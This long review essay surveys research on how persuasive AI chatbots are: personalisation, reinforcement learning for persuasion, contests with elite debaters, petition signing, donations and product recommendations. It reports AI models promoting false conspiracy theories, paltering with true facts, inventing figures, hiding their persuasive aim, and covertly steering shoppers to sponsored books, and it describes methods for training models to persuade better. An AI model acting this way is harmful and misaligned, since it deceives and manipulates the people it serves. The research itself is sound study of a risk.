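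*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports trials with 2,858 people in which conversations with AI improved political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. A survey in the same paper found that in the week before the 2024 election, about 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice. A chatbot's owner who wanted to influence these voters could easily instruct it to be persuasive, and users would have no obvious way to notice.

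### Knowing the listener

Much of the fear of AI persuasion concerns personalisation, and grew partly from claims that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had swayed the Brexit referendum and the American election of 2016 by targeting voters with personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of using such data: giving the AI the participant's initial rating and written reasons, training models on past conversations that included personal details, and letting the reward model use those details to choose replies. In the last two methods, the details included age, education, party and trust in AI. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

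This gain understates the value of knowing a listener, because in any conversation people explain what they think and what worries them, and an AI can respond to that without background information about them. The experiments measured only the added effect of the background information, which is much smaller than the difference between an AI that responds to what the person says and one that doesn't.

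The strongest evidence for a larger effect comes from Salvi and colleagues (2025), who had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic information about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4's odds of increasing the participant's agreement were 81% higher than a human opponent's. Without it, GPT-4 had no statistically clear advantage.

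Both results compare GPT-4 with humans, so they don't establish that personal information made the difference. Measuring its effect requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information, and the trial was too small to do that precisely. Even the 81% had a margin of error from 26% to 161%. One result can be clear and the other unclear even when the true difference between them is small.

Tailoring static messages to their readers has had mixed results. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT messages tailored to readers' psychological profiles were more persuasive than untailored ones. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in an experiment with more than 8,000 people, found that GPT-4's tailored political messages were no more persuasive than its general ones. For political conversations, 0.43 points is the better estimate, because it comes from far more people and compares the same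 persuaders with and without the data. It is much less useful for estimating what an AI could do with years of someone's private messages.

### The best combination

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive an AI would be if it used every advantage at once. They used a statistical model to predict the average effect of each combination of features they had tested, then measured the actual effect in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. It was 15.9 points overall and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed with the position. (An earlier version of the paper gave 26.5.) A shift of 26 points would move someone's rating of a policy from 30 to 56, just above the midpoint.

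The most persuasive AI in the study made 22.5 claims per conversation on average, compared with 5.6 in the study as a whole, and 30.0% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. If each claim adds 0.30 points, the 17 additional claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 points by which this AI beat the average.

The 15.9 points are a measured average, but treating them as the power of a "maximally persuasive AI" means extrapolating from the features the researchers tested. The study used models available by May 2025, and each participant had one short conversation. A newer model or a wider search for replies could be more persuasive, so the estimate isn't an upper limit. It also isn't a prediction of the effect in ordinary life, where people aren't paid to take part in political conversations.

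### Training an AI to persuade

Reinforcement learning goes further than choosing among replies, because it adjusts the AI to produce high-scoring ones more often. But if training rewards only success, ten failed attempts all get the same score, and the AI can't learn which came closest.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a way around this. During training, the AI gets an additional reward for changing the listener's estimated belief as the conversation proceeds, like the clicks of the combination lock. A small open model trained with both rewards won full or conditional agreement in 73.3% of conversations, compared with 61.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, and 56.6% for the small model trained without the additional reward. When the researchers rewarded only the change in belief, listeners often became sympathetic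 without committing themselves, and only 19.2% agreed outright, while 37.5% agreed with conditions.

Much of the other work on reinforcement learning for persuasion uses simulated listeners. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* reports that reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng et al., 2026) describes an AI that estimates the user's personality at every turn. Training it to avoid agreements that users later took back made such reversals rarer and slightly increased donations. An AI trained on simulated listeners may learn to exploit weaknesses that real people don't have.

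Some evidence from human readers suggests that simpler kinds of training can make a model more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) compares texts from a model trained on conspiracy material with texts from one that had also learned from examples of persuasive writing. The second model's texts changed readers' attitudes 73% more (0.178 against 0.103 on the study's scale). Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found no detectable benefit from training models to imitate successful conversations, but their models had already learned to converse in general. A model trained on conspiracy material may have had more to gain from good examples.

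Readers in the same study changed their minds least on subjects they knew from daily life, such as the impact of social media. A persuader can supply facts on such subjects too, but readers weigh those facts against years of their own experience.

### Does truth limit persuasion?

If evidence is what persuades people, an AI might be much better at arguing for the truth than against it, because the truth usually has more evidence on its side. A 2024 study in *Science* by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand seemed encouraging. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to their reasons over three exchanges. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, but hardly changed in a control group that talked to the AI about something else. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and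 judged 127 of them true and one misleading.

But the AI argued only against conspiracy theories, so the study couldn't show whether it would have been as persuasive arguing for them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both directions with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants chose theories they were unsure about, and the AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against them. Initial belief averaged about 55 out of 100 in the first experiment. There was no control group, because earlier studies had found that beliefs changed almost not at all without persuasion. These were the changes in belief, in points:

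| AI and instructions | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Unless the researchers told the AI to be accurate, its arguments against the theories were not consistently more persuasive on average than its arguments for them, even though fact-checking classed about nine in ten of the theories as false. Arguments against a theory were more likely to produce large changes. In the first experiment, they moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favor.

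By the same logic as the earlier ceiling, listeners who reasoned perfectly and knew the AI's aim would, unlike these participants, believe a false claim no more on average after the conversation than before. The participants evidently didn't know its aim. They rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as no more biased than the one that debunked them, and they thought its arguments were stronger. It also told them more that was new to them, perhaps because it made some of it up.

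Telling people about the persuader can weaken its effect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. This protects people from a dishonest AI, but it also makes an honest one less able to correct their mistakes. Correcting specific false claims also works. After participants in the first conspiracy experiment learned in a second AI conversation that the AI had misled them, and saw its false claims rebutted, their belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the experiment.

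Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds and barely affected its ability to debunk them. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the AI disobeyed its instruction to argue for the theory, often arguing against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the effect of ordinary GPT-4o. The remaining effect shows that an AI can mislead listeners even when each of its claims is true. It can palter, which means choosing true facts and leaving out their context so that they suggest a false conclusion. A fact-checker who examines the claims one at a time will find little wrong.

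These results can be reconciled with the British finding that inaccurate claims added nothing to persuasion. A persuader can find facts to support either side of most housing policies, but someone arguing that the government controls people's behaviour with aircraft trails will soon run out of facts and have to invent or insinuate. Keeping an AI honest therefore limits its persuasiveness most where the facts clearly favour one side.

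Making more false claims doesn't seem to be enough to make an AI more persuasive. When promoting conspiracy theories, Gemini 3 Pro made false claims 88.6% of the time and raised belief by 16.1 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so 40.7% of the time and raised it by 23.2. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that argument quality can matter more than the freedom to make things up.

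GPT-5.2, a fourth recent model in the same experiment, mostly refused to promote the theories. When instructed to argue for them, it argued against them in 62.5% of conversations, so belief in those conversations fell by 14.0 points on average. This shows that a company can make a capable model resist such instructions, but anyone who wanted to promote the theories could have used one of the other three models.

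Those three changed beliefs more than GPT-4o had in the earlier experiments. The comparison is loose because Costello and colleagues recruited each group separately and also asked the later participants to write a social media post. Still, it suggests that the British results from 2025 may not be the best that AI can do. People who are unsure about a theory are also easier to persuade than firm believers or sceptics, so these figures don't apply to someone whose mind is made up.

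The AI also influenced some participants much more than others. The estimated gap in belief between hearing the case for a theory and hearing the case against it was 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter and 39.1 points in the most persuadable. People who trusted AI moved further in both directions, and people who used it often moved less. Political views made no reliable difference. A persuader could use this kind of information to decide whom to approach. For a fraudster with many possible targets, that may help far more than tailoring the argument to each person, which added 0.43 points.

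## AI against skilled human persuaders

An effect of 10 or 15 points doesn't show that an AI persuades better than people do, because a skilled person might do as well in the same chat window. For years the evidence suggested the two were about equal. In *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (2023), Huang and Wang combined 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and found AI as persuasive as humans overall. The AI in those experiments took roles such as virtual assistant, robot journalist and doctor. According to a summary from City University of Hong Kong, humans had their largest advantage on some measures among people aged 25 to 40, perhaps because that group had less confidence in the technology.

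Early studies of language models also found, on average, almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. *The Persuasive Power of LLMs* (2025) pools eight of them, with 20,184 participants, and reports a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, or 0.2 points on a 100-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. Results varied considerably between studies, and a later version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), attributes much of the variation to context.

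Few of the human opponents in this research were experts, and the results against those few were mixed. In 2019 IBM's debating system, Project Debater, argued for preschool subsidies against the champion debater Harish Natarajan. Audience support for the subsidies fell from 79% to 62%, although more than half the audience thought the machine had taught them more than he had. A few years later, Hackenburg and Ibrahim found that GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of human persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 had no clear advantage over ordinary people in live debates unless it had personal information about the listener.

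### A quiz with money at stake

Ordinary people may be less persuasive than an AI because they aren't trying very hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, therefore paid the human persuaders for success. Of the 1,242 people they recruited, 354 became persuaders and the rest took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, either alone, while chatting with a human persuader, or while chatting with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and they knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

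| Answer the persuader argued for | Quiz takers who chose it, with Claude | With a paid human |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |

The percentages overstate both persuaders' influence. When a coin toss decides which of two answers the persuader argues for, a quiz taker who ignores the persuader will still agree half the time, however much she knows. Measured from 50%, Claude moved about 17.5% of answers in its direction and the humans about 10%. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers, but there was less room for a lead on correct answers, which most people choose anyway.

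Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders didn't. Liu and colleagues think quiz takers noticed that Claude was unreliable. Half of its advice was wrong by design, so a quiz taker who worked this out would have done best to ignore it. The researchers also found that Claude wrote with more conviction than the humans, which may have helped it early on. They used another model, DeepSeek v3, in a second study and concluded that persuasiveness also depends on the model.

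### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the 2026 study with the donation experiment, tested AI against much stronger human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The first three measured attitudes to ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and banning social media for under-16s. Listeners didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They could leave after two turns, and a typical conversation with a persuader lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

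Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI argued for the AI side. The researchers told each one to provide information, the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 experiments. The human side began with 132 random members of the public. To find more talented amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, and 56 competitive debaters. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

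The debaters had several advantages. The researchers let them vote on which policies everyone would argue about, told them the subjects three weeks ahead and paid them for about eight hours of research. Every group except the random members of the public competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. For each conversation, the tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus that rose with their success relative to the AI.

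| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | Subjects a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | £30 | 16 hours of research, 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

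The AI's effect was about 13.9 points across the first two experiments. The AI's leads over the human groups come from different experiments, so adding them to the human effects gives slightly different totals. Skill clearly matters in this task, since the tournament winners were about 50% more persuasive than the random group. But the AI's lead over the best human group was larger than the gap between random amateurs and elite debaters.

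Coaching made the debaters only slightly more persuasive, if at all. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of them used a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener. They could also practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own transcripts. Their messages became 19% longer and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims, but their effect rose by 1.0 point (margin of error −0.5 to 2.5), perhaps because they still had to think of each reply and type it themselves.

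An exceptional individual might have beaten the AI without raising the group's average much. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated 318 effects for 275 people, counting coached debaters twice, and none exceeded the AI's. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. The researchers adjusted each estimate towards the group's average, because someone with about 18 conversations can look very good or very bad by luck. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates beat the AI's by a margin that would normally count as statistically significant, but about 16 would have done so by chance if everybody had been as good as the AI. The study gives strong evidence that people who can beat the AI are rare among debaters and canvassers, though it can't rule out that one persuader in 10,000 is much better than the rest.

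### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. To test how much these differences in speed and length mattered, the researchers added an AI that had to write replies of about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one.

The models were bad at keeping to a length, so the researchers corrected the instruction every day:

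next target = (debaters' average − share collected × AI's average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

For example, if the AI had averaged 60 words halfway through, they would ask it for 42 words in the remaining conversations to bring the overall average down to 51.

The slowed AI did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (margin of error −1.7 to 1.6). The normal-speed AI beat the slowed one by 4.2 points. Listeners stayed for almost exactly as many turns with both AIs, so the normal-speed AI's advantage didn't come from longer conversations.

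The tie suggests that the AI chose words about as well as very good debaters do and then sent many more. If it understood people in a way that debaters don't, it should have chosen them better and won with only 51 words. However, the researchers slowed the AI by instructing it to be brief, and nobody had trained it to persuade in short messages. Training, or choosing the best of several candidate messages, might still produce an AI that wins at human speed.

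Judging by their average messages and turns, the ordinary AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation and the slowed AI roughly 330. Writing nearly six times as many words added 4.2 points. If every doubling of the word count adds the same amount, each adds about 1.7 points, and gaining another 4.2 points would require the AI to write about 11,000 words per conversation. Reading that many words at 240 a minute would take more than 45 minutes.

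Reading speed therefore severely limits how much an AI can gain by writing faster. Someone who did nothing but read for 14 minutes would get through about 3,400 words, less than twice what the AI already sends. By the same rough rule, filling all that time would add less than 1.5 points. Beyond that, a more persuasive AI would have to use the words better or hold people's attention for longer.

### Whether facts explain the lead

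Slowing the AI cut its fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale where each doubling counts the same, accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R-squared of 0.89). After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI no longer had a clear advantage over humans.

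The R-squared of 0.89 describes averages of only a handful of groups, so it is less impressive than it sounds. It was the same among the human persuaders alone, but they formed only four groups in these two experiments, and with four points, two unrelated quantities would produce an R-squared that high about 6% of the time. Groups that made more claims also wrote more words and, among the humans, had more practice, so any of these could have helped them persuade.

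The debaters' results don't fit the simplest version of the theory well. Their claims per conversation rose by 54%, or about 1.6 claims, which implies an increase from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI made about 12 but only tied with them. When the researchers included the slowed AI in their comparison, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at a given number of claims, although the margin of error (−0.1 to 3.0) included zero. Perhaps the debaters chose better facts, or explained more clearly why the facts mattered.

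Listeners' ratings give some support to the theory, because slowing the AI seems to have hurt the informational side of the conversation most. Ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much people had learned fell by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points, and the AI seemed more human.

But people may rate an argument as strong because it is long. In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments in favor of a comprehensive exam. Students whom the exam wouldn't affect agreed more after nine arguments than after three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Students who expected to take the exam found nine weak arguments less persuasive than three. A long reply full of figures could persuade an indifferent reader because it suggests the writer knows a lot, and an attentive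 reader because of the figures themselves.

Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varies words and facts independently. One AI could write 294 words containing two facts, another could write 51 words containing six, and a third could add true facts irrelevant to the policy. If irrelevant facts worked nearly as well as relevant ones, people would be responding to the appearance of knowledge. So far, the slowed-AI test shows that the AI's output of text caused its lead, but not that the facts in the text did.

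Some models were more accurate on average than the human groups, and others were far less accurate. Listeners barely noticed inaccuracy, understandably, since they heard 37 claims in 14 minutes and would have had to interrupt the conversation to check even one. A model that invents figures can therefore have the same advantage as one that looks them up, at least until somebody else corrects it.

### The opponents who stayed opposed

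Among listeners who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. The AI's share was 16.5 percentage points higher on average. Of the study's results, these switches look most like changing people's minds in the everyday sense.

About half of the opponents were still unconvinced after talking with some of the most persuasive AI systems available. They had nothing to lose by agreeing, since they only had to move a few sliders on a survey. A persuader who needs a particular opponent to agree would have roughly even odds in these easy conditions, and much worse odds if agreeing meant losing money or a job.

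The 48% also includes some people who would have crossed the midpoint after a neutral chat. They don't inflate the 16.5-point lead over human persuaders, because their share should be the same in both groups.

The AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed and 3.7 among those who started out fairly favourable, partly because the second group had less room to move. It was also somewhat larger among people who knew little about the subject, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4 among those who knew more. That fits the theory that the AI persuades by providing information, since people who know little about a subject are less likely to have heard the facts already.

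### Objections to the contest

Some participants may have reported more agreement than they felt because they guessed what the researchers wanted. Comparing them with the control group can't remove this error, because a neutral chat about another subject gives no hint of the wanted answer. But if the error added the same amount to every persuader's measured effect, the AI's lead would be unchanged.

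Politeness could explain the AI's lead only if participants were more polite when messages were longer and came faster, which is possible but not very plausible. In 2019 the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson told participants in several survey experiments what the researchers expected to find. This hardly changed the results, even when they offered money for the expected answer. The AI also beat the canvassers in the donation experiment, where agreeing cost people real pennies.

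Uneven dropout could also have distorted the comparison. Between 3.5% and 5% of matched listeners left without giving a final rating, and in the first two experiments fewer left when matched with the AI than with a human. The AI was still more persuasive when the researchers recalculated the results under the least favourable assumptions about who had left.

A more serious objection is that the experiment limited how quickly humans could send information. The researchers disabled copying and pasting for everyone, to keep humans from pasting in AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A debater who had done 16 hours of research therefore had to retype every statistic, at about 34 words a minute. A campaign volunteer who texts voters can paste in prepared answers, and with a good file of them might send nearly as much information as the AI. The experiment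 shows that AI beats people who have to compose each message live, but it probably overstates AI's advantage over a well-equipped campaign.

Holding the debates by phone would change the contest more. People speak about 150 words a minute, so a debater who spoke for half of a 14-minute call would deliver about 1,000 words, more than three times what the coached debaters typed. At 1.7 points per doubling, the extra words would add about 3 points and close most of the gap. The AI could not speak much faster without becoming hard to follow. This estimate assumes that spoken words persuade as well as written ones, which they may not, since listeners can't reread a figure. The researchers also cite experiments in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which attentive listening over video added nothing. Still, if the AI won because it wrote more, its lead should shrink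 on the phone.

The study left out people who might persuade better, including experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians, and anyone the listener already knew. A friend knows what the listener cares about and has a reputation to lose, and a doctor has authority that the listener can check. The researchers note that text messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. Beating strangers at typed debate is therefore poor evidence that an AI could overcome a spouse's advice. But an AI that someone has consulted every day for a year is not quite a stranger either, so a comparison of familiar persuaders could favour either the humans or the AI.

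The listeners were also paid about £12 an hour, which made them unusually willing to read 1,900 words about the pension age. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises the problem in its subtitle: "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". If the AI persuades mainly by writing more, it loses more than a human does when the listener reads only the first two sentences. The study didn't measure this, but the result for the slowed AI suggests that most of the AI's lead would disappear.

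AI has a good claim to super-persuasion in one setting, typed argument about policy with a stranger who has agreed to read. Its effect there is about 40% larger than that of coached champions. This supports Altman's forecast in a literal sense, since the AI can produce 294 words in a second and no human can type that fast. It gives hardly any support to the higher levels of persuasion, where the AI would need to find words that nobody else could.

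### How developers test for persuasion

AI companies have also run smaller tests, though their interest in persuasion has been less consistent. In 2023, the first version of OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. OpenAI's 2024 tests of GPT-4o included spoken conversations, which the debater study lacks. Talking with the AI changed people's political preferences only 65% as much as talking with a human did. In writing, GPT-4o beat professional authors in 3 of 12 comparisons but did no better than them overall. Humans had an advantage in speech then, but GPT-4o is too old for these results to show whether they still do.

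OpenAI tested its o1 model on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Raters found o1's replies more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply about 80% to 90% of the time. This is a much easier test than beating debaters, because many forum replies are careless. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks and said it would handle it through its rules for how models behave and how people may use them.

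In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to cause severe harm. Manipulation is narrower than persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as using deception to bypass that scrutiny. DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold, although the model raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16.1 points in experiments by Costello and colleagues. A model can therefore be quite good at misleading people and still fall below the threshold.

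The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supported the contest between AI and debaters and employs several of the researchers. That contest took seven months from the first conversation to the last, while companies release new models every few months. A persuasion test needs thousands of people, whereas tests of mathematics or hacking need only a computer. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, thinks it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive AI is now, or was even three months ago, and that people understand this ability much less well than AI's skill at hacking or mathematics.

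A cheaper test could reuse the debaters' results. A developer could run each new model on the same ten policies and compare its effect with the coached debaters' 9.7 points. About 3,500 new listeners and another 3,500 in a control group would be enough to detect a difference of one point. The comparison would be rougher than a live contest because opinion on the policies will drift and the listeners will differ. The developer should also run the slowed version, to learn whether models are getting better at choosing words and not just at producing them quickly. The fast AI of 2026 was not a new kind of persuader, but an AI that beat 9.7 points by a wide margin with 51 words at a time would be.

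## From changed opinion to action

In most experiments on AI persuasion, people only have to move a slider to show that they agree. But a fraudster needs someone to send money, and a clinic needs patients to turn up. People often fail to do things they favour, and they sometimes do things they barely care about because somebody asked. An AI's effect on opinions could therefore be larger or smaller than its effect on behaviour.

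### How much conduct follows from a changed mind

Psychologists distinguish a person's attitude towards an act from the intention to do it. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reviews decades of research on whether either one changes behaviour. On average, attitudes had a correlation of 0.30 with later behaviour, and intentions 0.42. Much of this correlation comes from habit, since someone who runs every week will both intend to run and do it. After adjustment for past behaviour, the correlations fell to 0.14 and 0.22.

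A better answer comes from randomised experiments that change people's intentions and then track what they do. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) collected 47 such tests, and later reviews did the same for exercise, diet and attitudes. The changes below are in standard deviations.

| What the experiments changed | Studies | Change in attitude or intention | Change in behaviour |
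|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions, many behaviours (2006 review) | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Intentions, physical activity (2012 review) | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Intentions, physical activity and diet (2016 review) | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Attitudes, many behaviours (2016 review) | 87 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

On a bell curve, a change of 0.66 would lift an average person's intention to about the 75th percentile, while a change of 0.36 would lift their behaviour only to about the 64th. Some of that change in behaviour may not have come from intentions. Webb and Sheeran found 15 other experiments that hardly changed intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20, perhaps by teaching people skills or giving them confidence. The first set of experiments changed intentions by 0.59 more than these did, but changed behaviour by only 0.16 more, about a quarter as much.

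One reason for the gap is that people usually act only when their motivation reaches a certain level. Suppose a woman and her neighbour would each give up an afternoon to get a vaccine only if they rated it at least 70 out of 100. An argument that raises her rating from 30 to 50 changes her opinion considerably, but she still doesn't go. A reminder that raises his rating from 68 to 71 is enough to get him to the clinic. A persuader can also lower the level required, for instance by finding a clinic that is open on Saturdays.

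Intentions also change before people can act on them. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 for people with stable intentions and 0.27 for people with unstable ones. Intentions also predict behaviour less well when the act is difficult or conflicts with other goals. Most AI experiments measure attitudes to a policy, which are even further from action than intentions are. Someone can favour a higher pension age for years without having an occasion to act on that view.

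### Signing real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that directly tested whether AI could change what people do. The experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026, involved 14,779 British adults and ten real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Leading models from several companies tried to persuade people to sign, and were instructed not to reveal that they were doing so. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

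Compared with the control group, the AI increased the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, it also led participants to give the organisation an extra 8 pence, or 4.9% of their bonus, which was between 50p and £4. Participants could also raise 3 pence for the organisation with each click in a tedious task, up to 100 clicks, but the AI added only 2.3 clicks. That effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

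In the second experiment, the AI affected people's actions more than their opinions. Support for the petitions rose by just 0.15 standard deviations, while signing rose by 19.7 percentage points. That is at least 0.39 standard deviations, because a yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of at most 50 points. Messages usually affect opinions more than actions. The pattern was reversed here, probably because the AI spent the conversation asking for one particular act that participants could do immediately.

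The set-ups that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few set-ups, the margins of error are wide (roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8), so there could still be a real connection. The correlations also compare set-ups rather than people, so they don't show whether someone who changed her mind was more likely to sign.

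The results for factual argument are more convincing. Instructing the AI to give facts about the issue, the method that works best on opinions, again changed support for the petition more than other instructions did. In the first experiment it shifted support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but the effects on signing were almost the same, at 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment it had the smallest effect on signing of the eight strategies, at 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments added 20.6. The other single strategies were emotional appeals, talk of future regret, telling participants they were the sort of person who acts on their values, and evidence that individual action makes a difference. An AI that could choose freely among the methods did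 best, at 23.7 points.

All eight strategies fell within 7.5 points of one another, so much of the effect may come from something they shared, such as seven minutes of attention to a single request. Participants in the control group could sign too, but nobody had spent time asking them to. The experiment would have needed another group that got a short written appeal or talked to a human campaigner to separate the AI's skill from the effect of being asked. Hackenburg and colleagues found effects similar to or larger than those in many earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassing, but the earlier experiments varied a great deal.

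### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but it increased signing mainly among those who did. Political scientists call the second effect mobilisation, getting people to act on views they already hold. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether supporters' opinions moved less only because they started near the top of the scale, and concluded that this did not explain the pattern.

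If people act only once their motivation reaches a certain level, this result would follow, because supporters start closer to that level than opponents do and may need only a nudge. The 19.7 points therefore don't mean that the AI converted a fifth of participants to a cause. That distinction may hardly matter to a campaign, which gains little from supporters who do nothing.

Mobilisation helps a persuader much less when he needs one particular person to act against her wishes. A bank clerk who opposes an improper transfer, for example, has no support for it that he could mobilise. But she may want very much to help a frightened customer, and a fraudster who presents the transfer as help can mobilise that motive. He still has to deceive her about what the transfer is, but he doesn't have to change what she values.

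### One pound for charity

For the donation experiment described earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation out of the £1 bonus by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

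Most of the AI's 14.7-pence lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Even if each extra donor had given the whole pound, that would account for only 6 pence of the lead. Donors who had talked to the AI also gave 12.9 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser.

Measured as a share of the bonus, the AI's effect was also about four times as large as in the first petition experiment, where it had mostly asked for something else. The two experiments used different models and charities too, but an AI is probably much better at getting people to do what it asks than at creating general goodwill that later leads to action.

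The experiment was very different from the canvassers' usual work. They had to type, and participants could give at most £1, whereas the canvassers' past donors had given about £36.50 each. The researchers had also only just given participants that money. Many people who would happily give away an unexpected pound would hesitate to give £36 they had earned.

### Which book, and whether it is worth a dollar

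A chatbot that recommends products has an easier task, because the customer has already decided to choose something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When an ordinary search engine placed sponsored books near the top of its results, 22.4% of people chose one, hardly more than by chance. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one.

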